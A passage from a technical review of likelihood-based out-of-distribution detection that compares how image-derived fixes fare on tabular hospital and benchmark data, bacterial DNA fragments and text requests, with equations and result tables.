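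Zhang and Wischik therefore regard the likelihood ratio as the principled test and the raw density as a special case of it. The ratio also has the invariance that Le Lan and Dinh want, because re-encoding the data multiplies both densities by the same factor. But someone still has to choose the proxy for the OOD distribution. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024), which uses the same framework, describes this proxy as incorporating "human subjective understanding" of OOD data. In the repairs proposed for images, much of that understanding concerns pixels. Zhang and Wischik leave open how well one proxy works for many kinds of OOD input.

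### What the image repairs need from a table row

The repairs depend on six properties that images usually have.

| Requirement | Repairs that depend on it |
|---|---|
| A background separable from the content | Background model, Projection Regret |
| A corruption that destroys meaning but keeps the background | Background model |
| A compressor with output in the same units as the model's score | Complexity correction |
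| A broad reference collection in the same format | General image model, outlier loss |
| A grid with correlated neighbours | Last-scale scoring, cycle mask, local reference model, checkerboard inpainting |
| Features of one type | Pixel-based reconstruction errors, intrinsic dimension |

As a test case, suppose each row of a hospital dataset contains a patient's age, sex, ward, blood sodium, number of earlier admissions and smoking status, with some values missing. The following checks are inferred from how the repairs work, not from experiments.

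No column of this record is background in the way that a black surround is, since even age, for example, may be irrelevant to one diagnosis and decisive for another. Background occupies different pixels in each image, but a column that is irrelevant to a given diagnosis is irrelevant in every row, so an analyst who can identify it can delete it.

Corrupting a row of tabular data has less predictable effects than corrupting an image. Changing a patient's sodium from 138 to 139 has almost no effect, while changing the age from 70 to 7 may contradict much of the rest of the record, and neither change separates meaning from background.

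The units of a compressor are also a problem. Pixel values have a fixed precision, so a model's log-probability and a compressed file's size can both be measured in bits per value. To turn a density for sodium into a probability, one must multiply it by the width of a measurement step, and each continuous column needs its own width. An ordinary compressor would also shorten a single row very little, because a short row has no long runs or repeated patterns. The compressed size would mostly depend on how many characters the values take up, so writing 138 as 138.00 could make a patient look more complex.

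For tabular data, a broad reference collection must have the same columns as the training data. A table of bank customers cannot be converted into a table of patients the way any photograph can be converted into a 32 × 32 colour image. Records from many hospitals could serve as a reference for patient data if their columns matched, but they would resemble the MRI reference of Schirrmeister and colleagues more than a universal collection like Tiny Images.

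The clearest difference between images and tables is that pixels lie on a grid. Wang and colleagues found that a simple test of linear autocorrelation, which measures how pixel values relate to others at fixed distances, often separates the usual image datasets. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would destroy this signal. The order of a table's columns carries no information about the patients, so a detector should not depend on whether sodium is next to age or smoking status. Methods that group neighbouring pixels or hide them in a checkerboard therefore have no natural counterpart for tables. Inpainting could partly carry over, because a model can still predict a hidden column from the others if they are related, but the choice of columns to hide would need a different justification.

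Finally, all pixel values are intensities on the same scale, so one error measure works for the whole image. The record mixes measurements, counts, categories and missing entries. The distance between two wards has no meaning if the wards are only numbered labels, and small Gaussian noise cannot turn one ward into another. Intrinsic dimension is similarly hard to apply, since it counts directions in which data vary continuously. A combined log-likelihood also causes problems, because it adds log-densities, which have no upper limit, to log-probabilities, which cannot exceed zero. A nearly constant measurement can therefore receive a very high density and dominate the total.

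### Resampling the columns

The background model seems the easiest repair to adapt, because any table can be corrupted. The obvious corruption replaces a value with one from the same column of a randomly chosen row. The new value is plausible by itself but unrelated to the rest of its row. The consequences follow from a short calculation, which is again theoretical and not a published experiment.

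Suppose one resamples all $D$ columns independently, and let $p_j$ be the marginal distribution of column $j$, meaning its distribution when one ignores the other columns. A perfect background model then learns the product of the marginals:

$$p_{\theta_0}(x) = \prod_{j=1}^{D} p_j(x_j).$$

With a perfect main model as well, the likelihood ratio is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{D}\log p_j(x_j).$$

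If the columns are independent, $p(x)$ equals the product of the marginals, so the log-ratio between them is zero for every row with nonzero probability under the model. The detector then cannot distinguish an average patient from one with an extreme sodium level. With real models, the log-ratio would reflect only the difference between their estimation errors.

A lower corruption rate does not help. If each value is resampled with probability $\mu$, the background distribution is a weighted average over all possible sets $S$ of resampled columns:

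$$p_{\theta_0}(x) = \sum_{S}\mu^{|S|}(1-\mu)^{D-|S|}\,p(x_{\mathrm{rest}})\prod_{j \in S}p_j(x_j).$$

Here $x_{\mathrm{rest}}$ contains the columns outside $S$. With independent columns, every term contains the same product of marginals and the weights sum to one, so the ratio is still zero. Drawing replacements uniformly from each column's range would avoid this. But replacing every value this way would make the background density constant, and the ratio would rank rows exactly as the raw likelihood does.

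When the columns are related, the ratio measures only their relationship. The next table gives scores for two standard Gaussian columns with a correlation of 0.9, after full resampling. The scores are in nats, and a low score marks a row as OOD.

| Row | Log-density | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| (2, 2) | −3.1 | 2.7 |
| (2, −2) | −41.0 | −35.2 |
| (5, 5) | −14.2 | 12.7 |

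The ratio correctly rejects (2, −2), whose columns are inconsistent with each other. But it ranks (5, 5) as the most normal of the four rows, although both values lie five standard deviations above the mean. Each value is so rare on its own that their agreement makes the row score as far more normal.

The ratio also equals the row's log-density after each column is converted to percentiles. Taking the logarithm of a column therefore does not change the ratio, but the ratio does not measure how unusual each value is by itself. The raw density would flag both (2, −2) and (5, 5). Kim and colleagues report that likelihood inversion is rare on tables, so subtracting this background model could make a working detector worse.

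## Tables of mixed features

Adapting the image repairs to tables makes sense only if the raw likelihood fails on tables. To find out how often it does, Kim and colleagues tested it on all 47 tables in ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detection. They used every table to avoid picking ones that suited their method. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, and their anomalies include fraudulent payments and cases of disease.

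### A likelihood threshold on 47 tables

The generative model was NICE, an early normalizing flow. Like the constant-volume Glow in the 2018 experiments, it has the same log-determinant for every input, so the log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x)\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The detector therefore measures each row's distance from the centre of the Gaussian and flags the most distant rows. It uses no reference model or other correction.

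For each table, Kim and colleagues trained the flow on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half together with all the anomalies. They averaged the results over ten runs and compared them with those of 13 other detectors, six older methods and seven neural networks. The next table shows the flow and five of the other detectors. DRL and ICL are neural detectors designed for tables. The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around a row with the density around its neighbours, and isolation forest counts the random splits needed to separate a row from the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA) scores a row by the error in reconstructing it from a few linear combinations of the columns.

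| Detector | Mean AUROC | Average rank out of 14 | Tables in the top two | Tables ranked ninth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE likelihood | 0.8575 | 3.74 | 40% | 6% |
| DRL | 0.8363 | 5.04 | 21% | 9% |
| ICL | 0.8208 | 5.70 | 30% | 26% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.8169 | 6.11 | 17% | 26% |
| Isolation forest | 0.8014 | 6.23 | 19% | 21% |
| PCA | 0.7715 | 7.13 | 15% | 45% |

The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one table, yeast, where it was 0.4652. On four others it was between 0.5 and 0.6. Some other detectors fell below 0.5 more often. PCA did so on six tables, including Wilt, where it scored 0.291 and the flow scored 0.907. The flow ranked ninth or lower on only three tables. It scored above 0.97 on all three, and nearly every other detector also did well on them.

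Kim and colleagues also tried the typicality test, one of the fixes developed for images, with the same trained flows. Mean AUROC fell from 0.8575 to 0.8184, and the share of tables on which the method ranked in the top two fell from 40% to 26%. This would be expected if anomalies already receive low likelihoods, because the test also flags high-likelihood rows, which would then be mostly normal. The exception was yeast, where the test improved AUROC by about 8%.

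A more flexible flow did not help either. RealNVP, whose layers scale values as well as shift them, had a mean AUROC of 0.8480, slightly below that of NICE but still above those of all 13 competing methods.

### When a low score counts as a failure

An AUROC below 0.5 does not show whether the generative model is at fault or the two groups are simply hard to tell apart. Kim and colleagues therefore define a "counterintuitive" failure by comparison with other detectors. If $A_0$ is the AUROC of the likelihood and $A_1, \dots, A_k$ are those of the rivals, a failure requires both

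$$\frac{1}{k}\,\#\{i : A_i > A_0\} > \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{i:\,A_i > A_0}(A_i - A_0) > \gamma.$$

More than a share $\beta$ of the other detectors must beat the likelihood, each by more than $\gamma$. CIFAR-10 vs SVHN easily meets both conditions, since Glow scores about 0.06 and other detectors score above 0.9. Yeast does not meet both conditions. Seven of the 13 other detectors beat the flow on Yeast, but one did so by only 0.0002. Eight of the 13 scored below 0.5, and the best scored only 0.6315.

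The main test combined values of $\beta$ from 8/13 to 12/13 with values of $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.6, and no table counted as a failure. However, no rival beat the flow by more than 0.1663 on any table, so this range of $\gamma$ could not have produced a failure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the size of the largest deficit and provide several further checks:

- They lowered $\gamma$ to 0.002 and still found no failure. The first one appears when $\gamma$ is below 0.001, on a table called Lymphography, where the flow scored 0.9746.
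- They repeated the main test with only the older detectors as rivals, and then with only the neural ones. Neither change produced a failure.
- They replaced the smallest gap in the second condition with the mean or the largest gap, again without finding a failure.

Even with these checks, the definition can miss a real failure, because its second condition uses the smallest gap and one poor rival is enough to make that gap small. Suppose the flow scores 0.05, twelve rivals score 0.95 and the last scores 0.06. This would not count as a failure for any $\gamma$ of 0.01 or more. Using the largest gap would solve the problem, but Kim and colleagues did so with the original values of $\gamma$, which were already larger than any deficit in their data. The raw scores are better evidence than the definition. The flow scored below 0.5 on one of the 47 tables, and no rival was far ahead of it on any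 table.

Kim and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for the flow and kept the one with the highest mean AUROC over all 47 tables. They tuned the rivals in the same way, except for two that have no settings. This requires labelled anomalies, which a real user would not have, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic for all the tuned detectors. In response, they also chose the best settings for each table separately. The flow gained only 0.012 from this, less than any other neural detector with settings of comparable importance, while DRL gained 0.023. The flow still came first, with 0.8691 to DRL's 0.8596, but its lead over DRL shrank from 0.021 to less than 0.01.

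Real training data may also contain undetected anomalies. Kim and colleagues mixed anomalies into the training rows of three tables. Raising the number of anomalies from 1% to 5% of the number of normal rows lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04.

### What the number of columns changes

Kim and colleagues attribute the success on tables partly to their small number of columns. Their argument extends the entropy identity, which splits the likelihood gap into terms for model fit and entropy. Suppose the training data have $d$ independent columns with the same distribution $p$, each column of the OOD data has the distribution $q$, and the model is perfect. The gap between the average log-likelihoods is then

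$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = d\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \mathbb{H}(q) - \mathbb{H}(p)\big).$$

If the bracket is negative, the averages invert, and the inversion grows in proportion to the number of columns.

The main theorem lets each column have its own distribution, $p_i$ for the training data and $q_i$ for the OOD data. If the averages invert, the theorem gives a lower bound on the gap:

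$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] \ge d\,\min_i\big(\mathbb{H}(q_i) - \mathbb{H}(p_i)\big).$$

For a fixed entropy difference, the bound falls linearly with $d$. Another version allows columns within a block to depend on each other in any way, provided the blocks are independent. If every column on its own favours inversion by at least a fixed amount, and the scores do not vary too widely, the highest possible AUROC also tends to zero as columns are added.

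The theorem describes how severe an inversion can become, but not how often tables satisfy its conditions. A falling lower bound allows a larger inversion but does not guarantee one. Inversion can also occur with few columns, since the earlier example with two Gaussians gave an AUROC of 0.295 in one dimension.

A special case explains more clearly why narrow tables are safer. Kim and colleagues show that for two Gaussians with means $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ and standard deviations $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_Q$ in every column, the averages invert when

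$$\|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|^2 < d\,(\sigma_P^2 - \sigma_Q^2).$$

Suppose every column has a standard deviation of 1 in the training data and 0.5 in the anomalies, and the anomalies' mean is shifted in one column. With 10 columns, a shift of 2.7 training standard deviations is enough to prevent the inversion. The required shift rises to 8.7 with 100 columns and to 48 with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. One badly wrong measurement can therefore determine the ranking in a table with few columns, but in an image the low variance of all the other values would outweigh it.

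To test the effect of dimension, the researchers used independent component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of statistically independent patterns. They kept a fixed number of these components and trained a RealNVP with fully connected networks on them.

| Pair | 1,024 components | 512 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.084 | 0.116 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.121 | 0.178 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
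| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.914 | 0.862 |

As the theory predicts, using fewer components weakened the inversion on the first three pairs and made detection harder on the last. But even with 30 components, about as many as an ordinary table has columns, AUROC stayed below 0.5 on all three inverted pairs. Low dimensionality therefore can't be the only reason detection succeeds on tables.

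The widest table in ADBench, InternetAds, gives mixed evidence on whether high dimension harms detection on tables. Kim and colleagues first reduced its 1,555 columns to 500 principal components. Dropping a tenth of these components raised the flow's AUROC from 0.818 to 0.858. But the flow scored 0.875 with all the original columns, so the table's width did not cause an inversion. Kim and colleagues accept that this test does not prove such harm.

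### Correlation and the type of anomaly

Relations between the columns of a table are usually specific to the dataset, whereas neighbouring pixels resemble each other in images generally. A row that breaks such a relation should be harder to predict and receive a lower likelihood.

Kim and colleagues compared the strength of these relations by dividing each dataset's intrinsic dimension by the number of values recorded per data point. The ratio is low when the values strongly determine each other, because the data then vary in few directions. They estimated the intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, which uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

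| Dataset | Recorded values | Intrinsic dimension | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 15 | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 11 | 0.4% |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 7 | 0.2% |
| Satellite (table) | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Magicgamma (table) | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Waveform (table) | 21 | 17 | 81% |

The ratio was below 2% for all the image datasets and much higher for these tables. Using only half the rows or rescaling the columns hardly changed the TwoNN estimates. But the size of the contrast depends on the estimator. One based on principal components gave a dimension of only 2 for both Satellite and Waveform, which would reduce their ratios to about 6% and 10%.

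The link between the ratio and detection is less certain. The flow ranked third or lower on 28 tables, and 82% of these had a ratio below 0.5. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that strong correlation makes detection harder. But they don't report this percentage for the other 19 tables, so low ratios may be just as common where the flow ranked higher.

They name genomic and metagenomic data as likely exceptions to their findings. Such tables can have tens of thousands of columns, many of which measure similar things and rise and fall together. ADBench contains no raw data of this kind, and specialists usually condense it before looking for anomalies.

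The type of anomaly matters as well. Kim and colleagues used the Satellite table to simulate four types:

| Type | How they made the anomalies | AUROC of the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Same cluster centres, with five times the covariance | 0.992 |
| Global | Uniform values over slightly more than each column's range | 1.000 |
| Clustered | Cluster centres multiplied by five | 1.000 |
| Dependency | Realistic values in each column, with no relation between columns | 1.000 |

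These results are good, but they do not test the case that causes trouble with images. All four types are at least as spread out as the normal data, so the entropy identity gives no reason to expect an inversion. The tabular counterpart of the house-number images would be anomalies that are too regular, such as invented records whose values all lie close to the average.

### Two tables from particle physics

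An earlier experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues had less favourable results. They used two physics tables, HEPMASS and MINIBOONE, in which each row is either a signal of interest or background. They removed columns in which the same values recurred too often, leaving 15 and 50 columns respectively, then trained a RealNVP flow on one class and used the other as OOD data.

| Training class | OOD class | HEPMASS | MINIBOONE |
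|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Signal | 0.838 | 0.727 |
| Signal | Background | 0.707 | 0.876 |

The training class had the higher average likelihood in all four cases, so there was no inversion, but the likelihoods of the two classes overlapped considerably. Kim and colleagues object that without other detectors for comparison, it is unclear whether the flow did badly or the classes are hard to separate. The scores are similar to those on many ADBench tables. The experiment does show that a detector can be unreliable even without inversion. A detector with an AUROC of 0.707 puts nearly three in ten pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar row in the wrong order.

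### Patient groups in hospital records

Medical records provide a harder test because the OOD inputs are often ordinary patients from a different group. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used two databases of US intensive care patients. MIMIC-III comes from one hospital in Boston, and eICU comes from many hospitals. For each of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH, they calculated six statistics over seven overlapping time windows, which gave 588 columns.

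The experiments used two simple density models. One was probabilistic PCA, which fits a Gaussian that varies mainly along a few directions, here 15, and uses the log-probability as the score. The other was an autoencoder with a code of 15 numbers, scored by reconstruction error. Each experiment removed one patient group from the training data and tested whether the models flagged it as unfamiliar. The groups included newborns, men, women, Black patients, white patients, elective and emergency admissions, and patients with kidney failure, epilepsy, thyroid disorders or complicated high blood pressure.

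Only the newborns in MIMIC-III were clearly recognisable. Both models detected the other groups poorly, although many columns differed significantly between those groups and the remaining patients (81% of columns for elective admissions in eICU). A significant difference between averages can be far too small to identify individuals. With 3,000 patients in each group, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation is highly significant, but a detector using that column alone would have an AUROC of about 0.53.

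Predictions can be worse for the groups that detectors miss. Most of the neural networks that Ulmer and colleagues trained to predict death in hospital had an AUROC of about 0.85 on MIMIC-III. When they trained the networks without emergency patients and then tested them on those patients, the AUROC fell to between 0.71 and 0.75. The OOD detectors identified these patients at close to chance level.

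*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) extended the comparison to seven density-based methods, including a normalizing flow. It used similar statistics over time windows for 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. The easier tests used one database for training and the other as OOD data. The harder tests divided a single database by patient group. The table shows AUROC for six of the methods. HI-VAE is a variational autoencoder designed for columns of different types.

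| Training data vs OOD data | Autoencoder | VAE | HI-VAE | Flow | Probabilistic PCA | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU vs MIMIC-IV | 0.965 | 0.958 | 0.567 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| MIMIC-IV vs eICU | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.688 | 0.874 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| eICU, white patients vs others | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.443 | 0.611 | 0.591 | 0.560 |
| eICU, over 70 vs younger | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.444 | 0.497 | 0.513 | 0.495 |
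| MIMIC-IV, over 70 vs younger | 0.568 | 0.570 | 0.568 | 0.516 | 0.568 | 0.553 |
| MIMIC-IV, cardiac unit vs other units | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.791 | 0.318 | 0.751 | 0.735 |

The seventh method, a Gaussian process with a neural network, scored 0.598 on the cardiac unit test and did not stand out on the other tests. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested 17 detectors that use a classifier trained to predict death in hospital. Neither these detectors nor the density-based methods scored above 0.57 on either age test.

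On the cardiac unit test, the flow gave patients from other units higher likelihoods than the cardiac patients it had trained on. The result was consistent over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.039, and the other density-based methods all scored at least 0.28 higher. This clear inversion on a table would not count as a failure with $\gamma = 0.3$, the lowest value in Kim and colleagues' main test, so their range of thresholds was too lenient to identify even a serious case.

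The flow was also worse than the autoencoder at detecting corrupted values. Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen column by ten, as a mistake with units might. The flow scored 0.702 on eICU and 0.538 on MIMIC-IV, while the autoencoder scored 0.805 and 0.764.

### Why the results differ

Many of the low scores in the hospital tests are due to overlap between groups. A 69-year-old patient and a 71-year-old patient can have the same heart rate, temperature and blood values. Every method did poorly on the age tests, so those results provide little evidence about likelihood in particular. ADBench also has tables on which all the detectors do poorly, but many of the anomalies in ADBench differ clearly from the normal rows.

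Overlap cannot explain the flow's result in the cardiac unit test, because other methods reached almost 0.8 there. One possible cause is the way the columns were built. For example, the lowest heart rate over a whole period always equals the lowest value in one of its two halves. Such relations hold for every patient, so they could have the same effect as smoothness in images, letting the flow predict many columns well even for patients unlike those in the training data. The hospital tables would then belong with the wide, strongly correlated tables that Kim and colleagues exclude from their conclusions. Nobody has tested this explanation on the cardiac data, and it can't be complete, because the flow did very well with similar columns when it was trained on eICU and MIMIC-IV was the OOD data.

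The type of flow may also have contributed. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used a masked autoregressive flow, which scales each value by an amount that depends on the values before it. Kim and colleagues also tried this type, but it trained stably on only seven of their tables. NICE did better on five of those seven, scoring 0.958 compared with 0.841 on the Ionosphere table. The log-determinant in NICE is the same for every row, so it cannot make an unfamiliar row more likely than a familiar one.

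Categorical columns seem a less likely cause. A flow needs numbers, so the usual approach is one-hot encoding, which replaces each categorical column with one column per category, containing a 1 for the right category and 0 for the others. The flow then treats these values as continuous measurements, which risks inflated densities. Still, NICE did well on tables with mostly categorical columns. Among the seven neural detectors that Kim and colleagues compared on such tables, it came first on nsl-kdd, a table of network connections, with a score of 0.960. On census it came second with 0.719, behind one that scored 0.748. Their theorems assume continuous distributions, so they do not cover categorical columns.

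HI-VAE, a model designed for mixed data, gives each column a distribution suited to its type, but it did not solve the problem in the hospital tests. It scored only 0.567 on eICU vs MIMIC-IV, where an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.965. On the cardiac unit test it averaged 0.791, with a standard deviation of 0.134 between runs. The autoencoder did as well on that test, with much more stable results and without any of the corrections developed for images.

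## DNA and text

DNA and text plausibly have a counterpart to the black area around a handwritten digit, whereas hospital records do not. Stretches of DNA differ in their overall mix of bases, and common words such as "the" and "of" appear in sentences on every subject. Both kinds of data are also sequences of symbols from a fixed set, so an autoregressive model gives them probabilities rather than densities, and nonlinear changes of scale cannot reorder the scores.

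### The bacteria benchmark

The background model was first developed for a problem in medical diagnosis. Laboratories can identify the bacteria behind an infection such as sepsis by sequencing DNA fragments from the patient's blood and classifying them. But a classifier can only assign them to classes in its training data, and by current estimates 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has yet described.

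*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced a benchmark that imitates this situation by dividing bacterial classes according to when biologists discovered them.

| Role in the benchmark | Discovered | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | before 2011 | 10 |
| OOD, for choosing settings | 2011–2016 | 60 |
| OOD, for the final test | after 2016 | 60 |

The team cut the genomes into fragments of 250 letters, a common output length for sequencing machines. Each letter is A, C, G or T, for the four chemical bases of DNA. The generative model was an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that processes a sequence one symbol at a time and predicts the next. It was trained on the ten known classes. On the final test, its likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.626, above the chance level of 0.5, so it did not invert but was a poor detector.

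### GC-content as background

The LSTM's likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C. This share varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. A fragment from an unknown class could therefore get a high likelihood because it was rich in G and C, even if it had none of the patterns typical of the known classes.

GC-content can greatly affect the probability of a DNA sequence. The best code that uses only letter frequencies needs 2 bits per letter if all four letters are equally common, but 1.88 if 70% of the letters are G or C. Over 250 letters, the difference is about 30 bits, or a factor of nearly a billion in probability.

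The corruption for DNA replaces randomly chosen letters with one of the other three, much as mutations do. It affects GC-content far less than it affects longer patterns. At a corruption rate of 0.1, a GC-content of 70% falls only to about 67%, but a specific sequence of ten letters stays intact only 35% of the time. A model trained on the corrupted fragments can therefore still learn the letter frequencies, as a background model needs to.

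| Detector | Needs class labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM likelihood | no | 0.626 |
| Likelihood ratio, corruption only | no | 0.732 |
| Likelihood ratio, corruption and weight penalty | no | 0.755 |
| Confidence of one classifier | yes | 0.634 |
| Average of 20 classifiers | yes | 0.695 |
| Rescaled classifier confidence (ODIN) | yes | 0.697 |

The ratio was roughly independent of GC-content, as intended, and outperformed every classifier-based method in the comparison. But when the threshold was set so that the detector classified 80% of one group correctly, it still misclassified 47% of the other, compared with 66% for the raw likelihood. Ren and Lakshminarayanan acknowledge that this is not accurate enough for real use.

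### Why the gain is smaller than on images

On Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, the same method raised AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994. The gain was larger than on DNA partly because the black background had pushed nearly all the digits' likelihoods in one direction, so cancelling its effect reversed an almost complete error. GC-content seems to act more like noise, since it can be higher or lower in new bacteria than in known ones, and removing noise makes a weak signal clearer without making it strong.

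The signal is weak partly because old and new bacteria are related. Classes count as new because of when biologists discovered them, not when they evolved, and they are scattered among the old ones on the evolutionary tree. The 2019 team used the frequencies of short letter combinations to calculate the genetic distance from each of the 60 test classes to its nearest known class. The correlation between this distance and the ratio's AUROC was 0.570, so more distant classes tended to be easier to detect. For the 20 classifiers, the correlation was only 0.277.

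DNA also contains little that a model can predict. Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić trained identical transformer networks on English text and on plant DNA (*Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, 2026). The networks predicted hidden tokens (the units into which software divides a sequence) from a vocabulary of 4,096. A uniform guess over this vocabulary has an entropy of 12 bits. The text models' predictions differed from a uniform guess by more than 10 bits on average, while those of DNA models with six-letter tokens differed by less than 1 bit.

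A fragment of 250 letters contains about 42 six-letter tokens. At less than 1 bit per token, everything such a model had learned would change the fragment's log-likelihood by less than about 42 bits. A GC-content of 70% could account for 30 of those bits, which leaves little for the patterns that distinguish one class from another. Rochkoulets and colleagues also found that DNA models with different random starting weights disagreed about the most likely tokens much more than text models did. Such disagreement would add noise to a likelihood ratio.

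These measurements come from plants, and bacterial DNA may be more regular. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021), a transformer trained on the bacteria benchmark guessed 48% of hidden letters correctly, compared with 25% by chance.

### Later results with DNA models

Fort and colleagues then trained that transformer to classify the ten known bacteria and measured how far a new fragment's features were from those of each class. This gave an AUROC of 0.775, slightly above the likelihood ratio's. When they also trained a small classifier on up to 100 examples from each test class, AUROC rose from 0.767 to 0.885, but such examples would not exist for bacteria that are still unknown.

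The figure of 0.775 depended on when training stopped. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) report in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* that it was a peak early in training, when the classifier was only 84% accurate. By the end of training, AUROC had fallen to 0.559. Subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, a version of the likelihood ratio for features, gave a more stable 0.720. The LSTM ratio of 2019 scored higher than 0.720 without using class labels, although its settings depended on the bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016.

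Much larger DNA models have since scored better on easier tests. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.5 trillion letters of DNA from wastewater to watch for pandemics. Its detector flags a sequence if the average negative log-likelihood per token exceeds 3. The test used 5,000 sequences of 100 letters from each source. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms into one score, with 1 as the best.

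| Source | Average negative log-likelihood per token | F1 against wastewater |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater | 1.24 | – |
| Human | 5.22 | 0.94 |
| Mouse | 5.38 | 0.91 |
| Random letters | 5.83 | 0.91 |

The raw likelihood works in this test without any reference model. But the wastewater sequences came from the model's own training data, so the test partly measures memorisation. If the scores are in nats, as is usual, they correspond to roughly 0.45 bits per letter for wastewater and 2.1 for human DNA. A uniform guess over four letters needs 2 bits, so the model had learned nothing useful about human DNA. Telling wastewater microbes from mammals is also much easier than recognising a new microbe among known ones. The bacteria benchmark tests that harder task, which is the one that matters for an emerging disease.

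*ViroBench* (2026) tracks the perplexity of a DNA model along a single genome, that of the Nipah virus, which was absent from the benchmark's training data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a perplexity of 4 on single letters means that the model does no better than guessing among the four letters. The procedure gives the model 512 letters at a time and scores only the last 16. The resulting curve shows which regions the model predicts well and which are atypical for it. The analysis helps interpret the genome but does not test whether a detector would have flagged the virus.

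### Replacing words at random

For text, the 2019 paper proposed, but did not test, the idea that frequent stop words, such as "the" and "of", are the background and the remaining words carry the meaning. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* for digital assistants, which receive requests they have no function to handle.

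They tested on two collections of short requests. They created the first, ROSTD, by having annotators write about 4,600 requests that an assistant for such things as alarms and weather could not handle. Other annotators then checked that the requests were outside the assistant's scope. The second, SNIPS, is an existing collection with seven types of request. They removed some of these types from the training data and treated them as OOD.

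The main and background models were both LSTMs. To train the background model, the team replaced each word in the training sentences with probability 0.5. They tried drawing the replacements uniformly from the vocabulary, in proportion to word frequency, and in proportion to the square root of word frequency.

| Score | AUROC, ROSTD | AUROC, SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| Ratio, uniform replacement | 0.947 | 0.900 |
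| Ratio, replacement by frequency | 0.936 | 0.940 |
| Ratio, replacement by square root of frequency | 0.964 | 0.927 |

The likelihood ratio helped a great deal on SNIPS with every replacement method. On ROSTD, where people wrote the OOD requests, two of the three methods lowered AUROC, and all three raised the false-positive rate at 95% recall, from 0.19 to between 0.20 and 0.42. Gangal and colleagues state that ratios always outperform the plain likelihood, which is true of their F1 scores but not of AUROC or the false-positive rate.

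One can see what the choice of replacement does by supposing that the corruption replaces every word. Let $f(w)$ be the frequency of word $w$, and let the probability of drawing it be proportional to $f(w)^a$. A perfect background model then treats all $n$ words of a sentence as independent, and the ratio is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - a\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f(w_i) + n\log Z,$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $f(w)^a$ over the vocabulary. With $a = 1$, the ratio removes all evidence from the rarity of single words, just as resampling the columns of a table removes evidence from extreme values. With $a = 0$, it keeps that evidence, and with $a = 0.5$, it keeps half. Rare words are useful evidence when a request to an alarm clock mentions Venmo, a payment service. This may be why replacement by frequency did worst on ROSTD, though it does not explain why uniform replacement also lowered the score.

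Category labels improved the results further. Gangal and colleagues trained an LSTM to model the sentences of each request type separately, then summed the probabilities over all types. With the square-root background model, this version reached 0.982 on ROSTD and 0.942 on SNIPS.

### Changes of topic and changes of style

The split into background and meaning assumes that a detector should ignore the background. Arora, Huang and He (2021) question this in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, where text can be OOD if either part changes. In a semantic shift, the features that determine the label change, for example when news on a new topic appears. In a background shift, the style or setting changes but the task stays the same, as when a system that judges film reviews receives restaurant reviews.

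They compared two detectors on 14 pairs of datasets. One used the perplexity of GPT-2, a language model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on the in-distribution texts, and the other used the confidence of RoBERTa, a text classifier of similar size. The table shows AUROC for four of the pairs. In SNLI and MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training data vs OOD data | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
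|---|---|---|---|
| News, five topics vs 36 others | semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Encyclopedia entries, four categories vs ten others | semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) vs business reviews (Yelp) | background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| SNLI vs MNLI | background | 0.967 | 0.756 |

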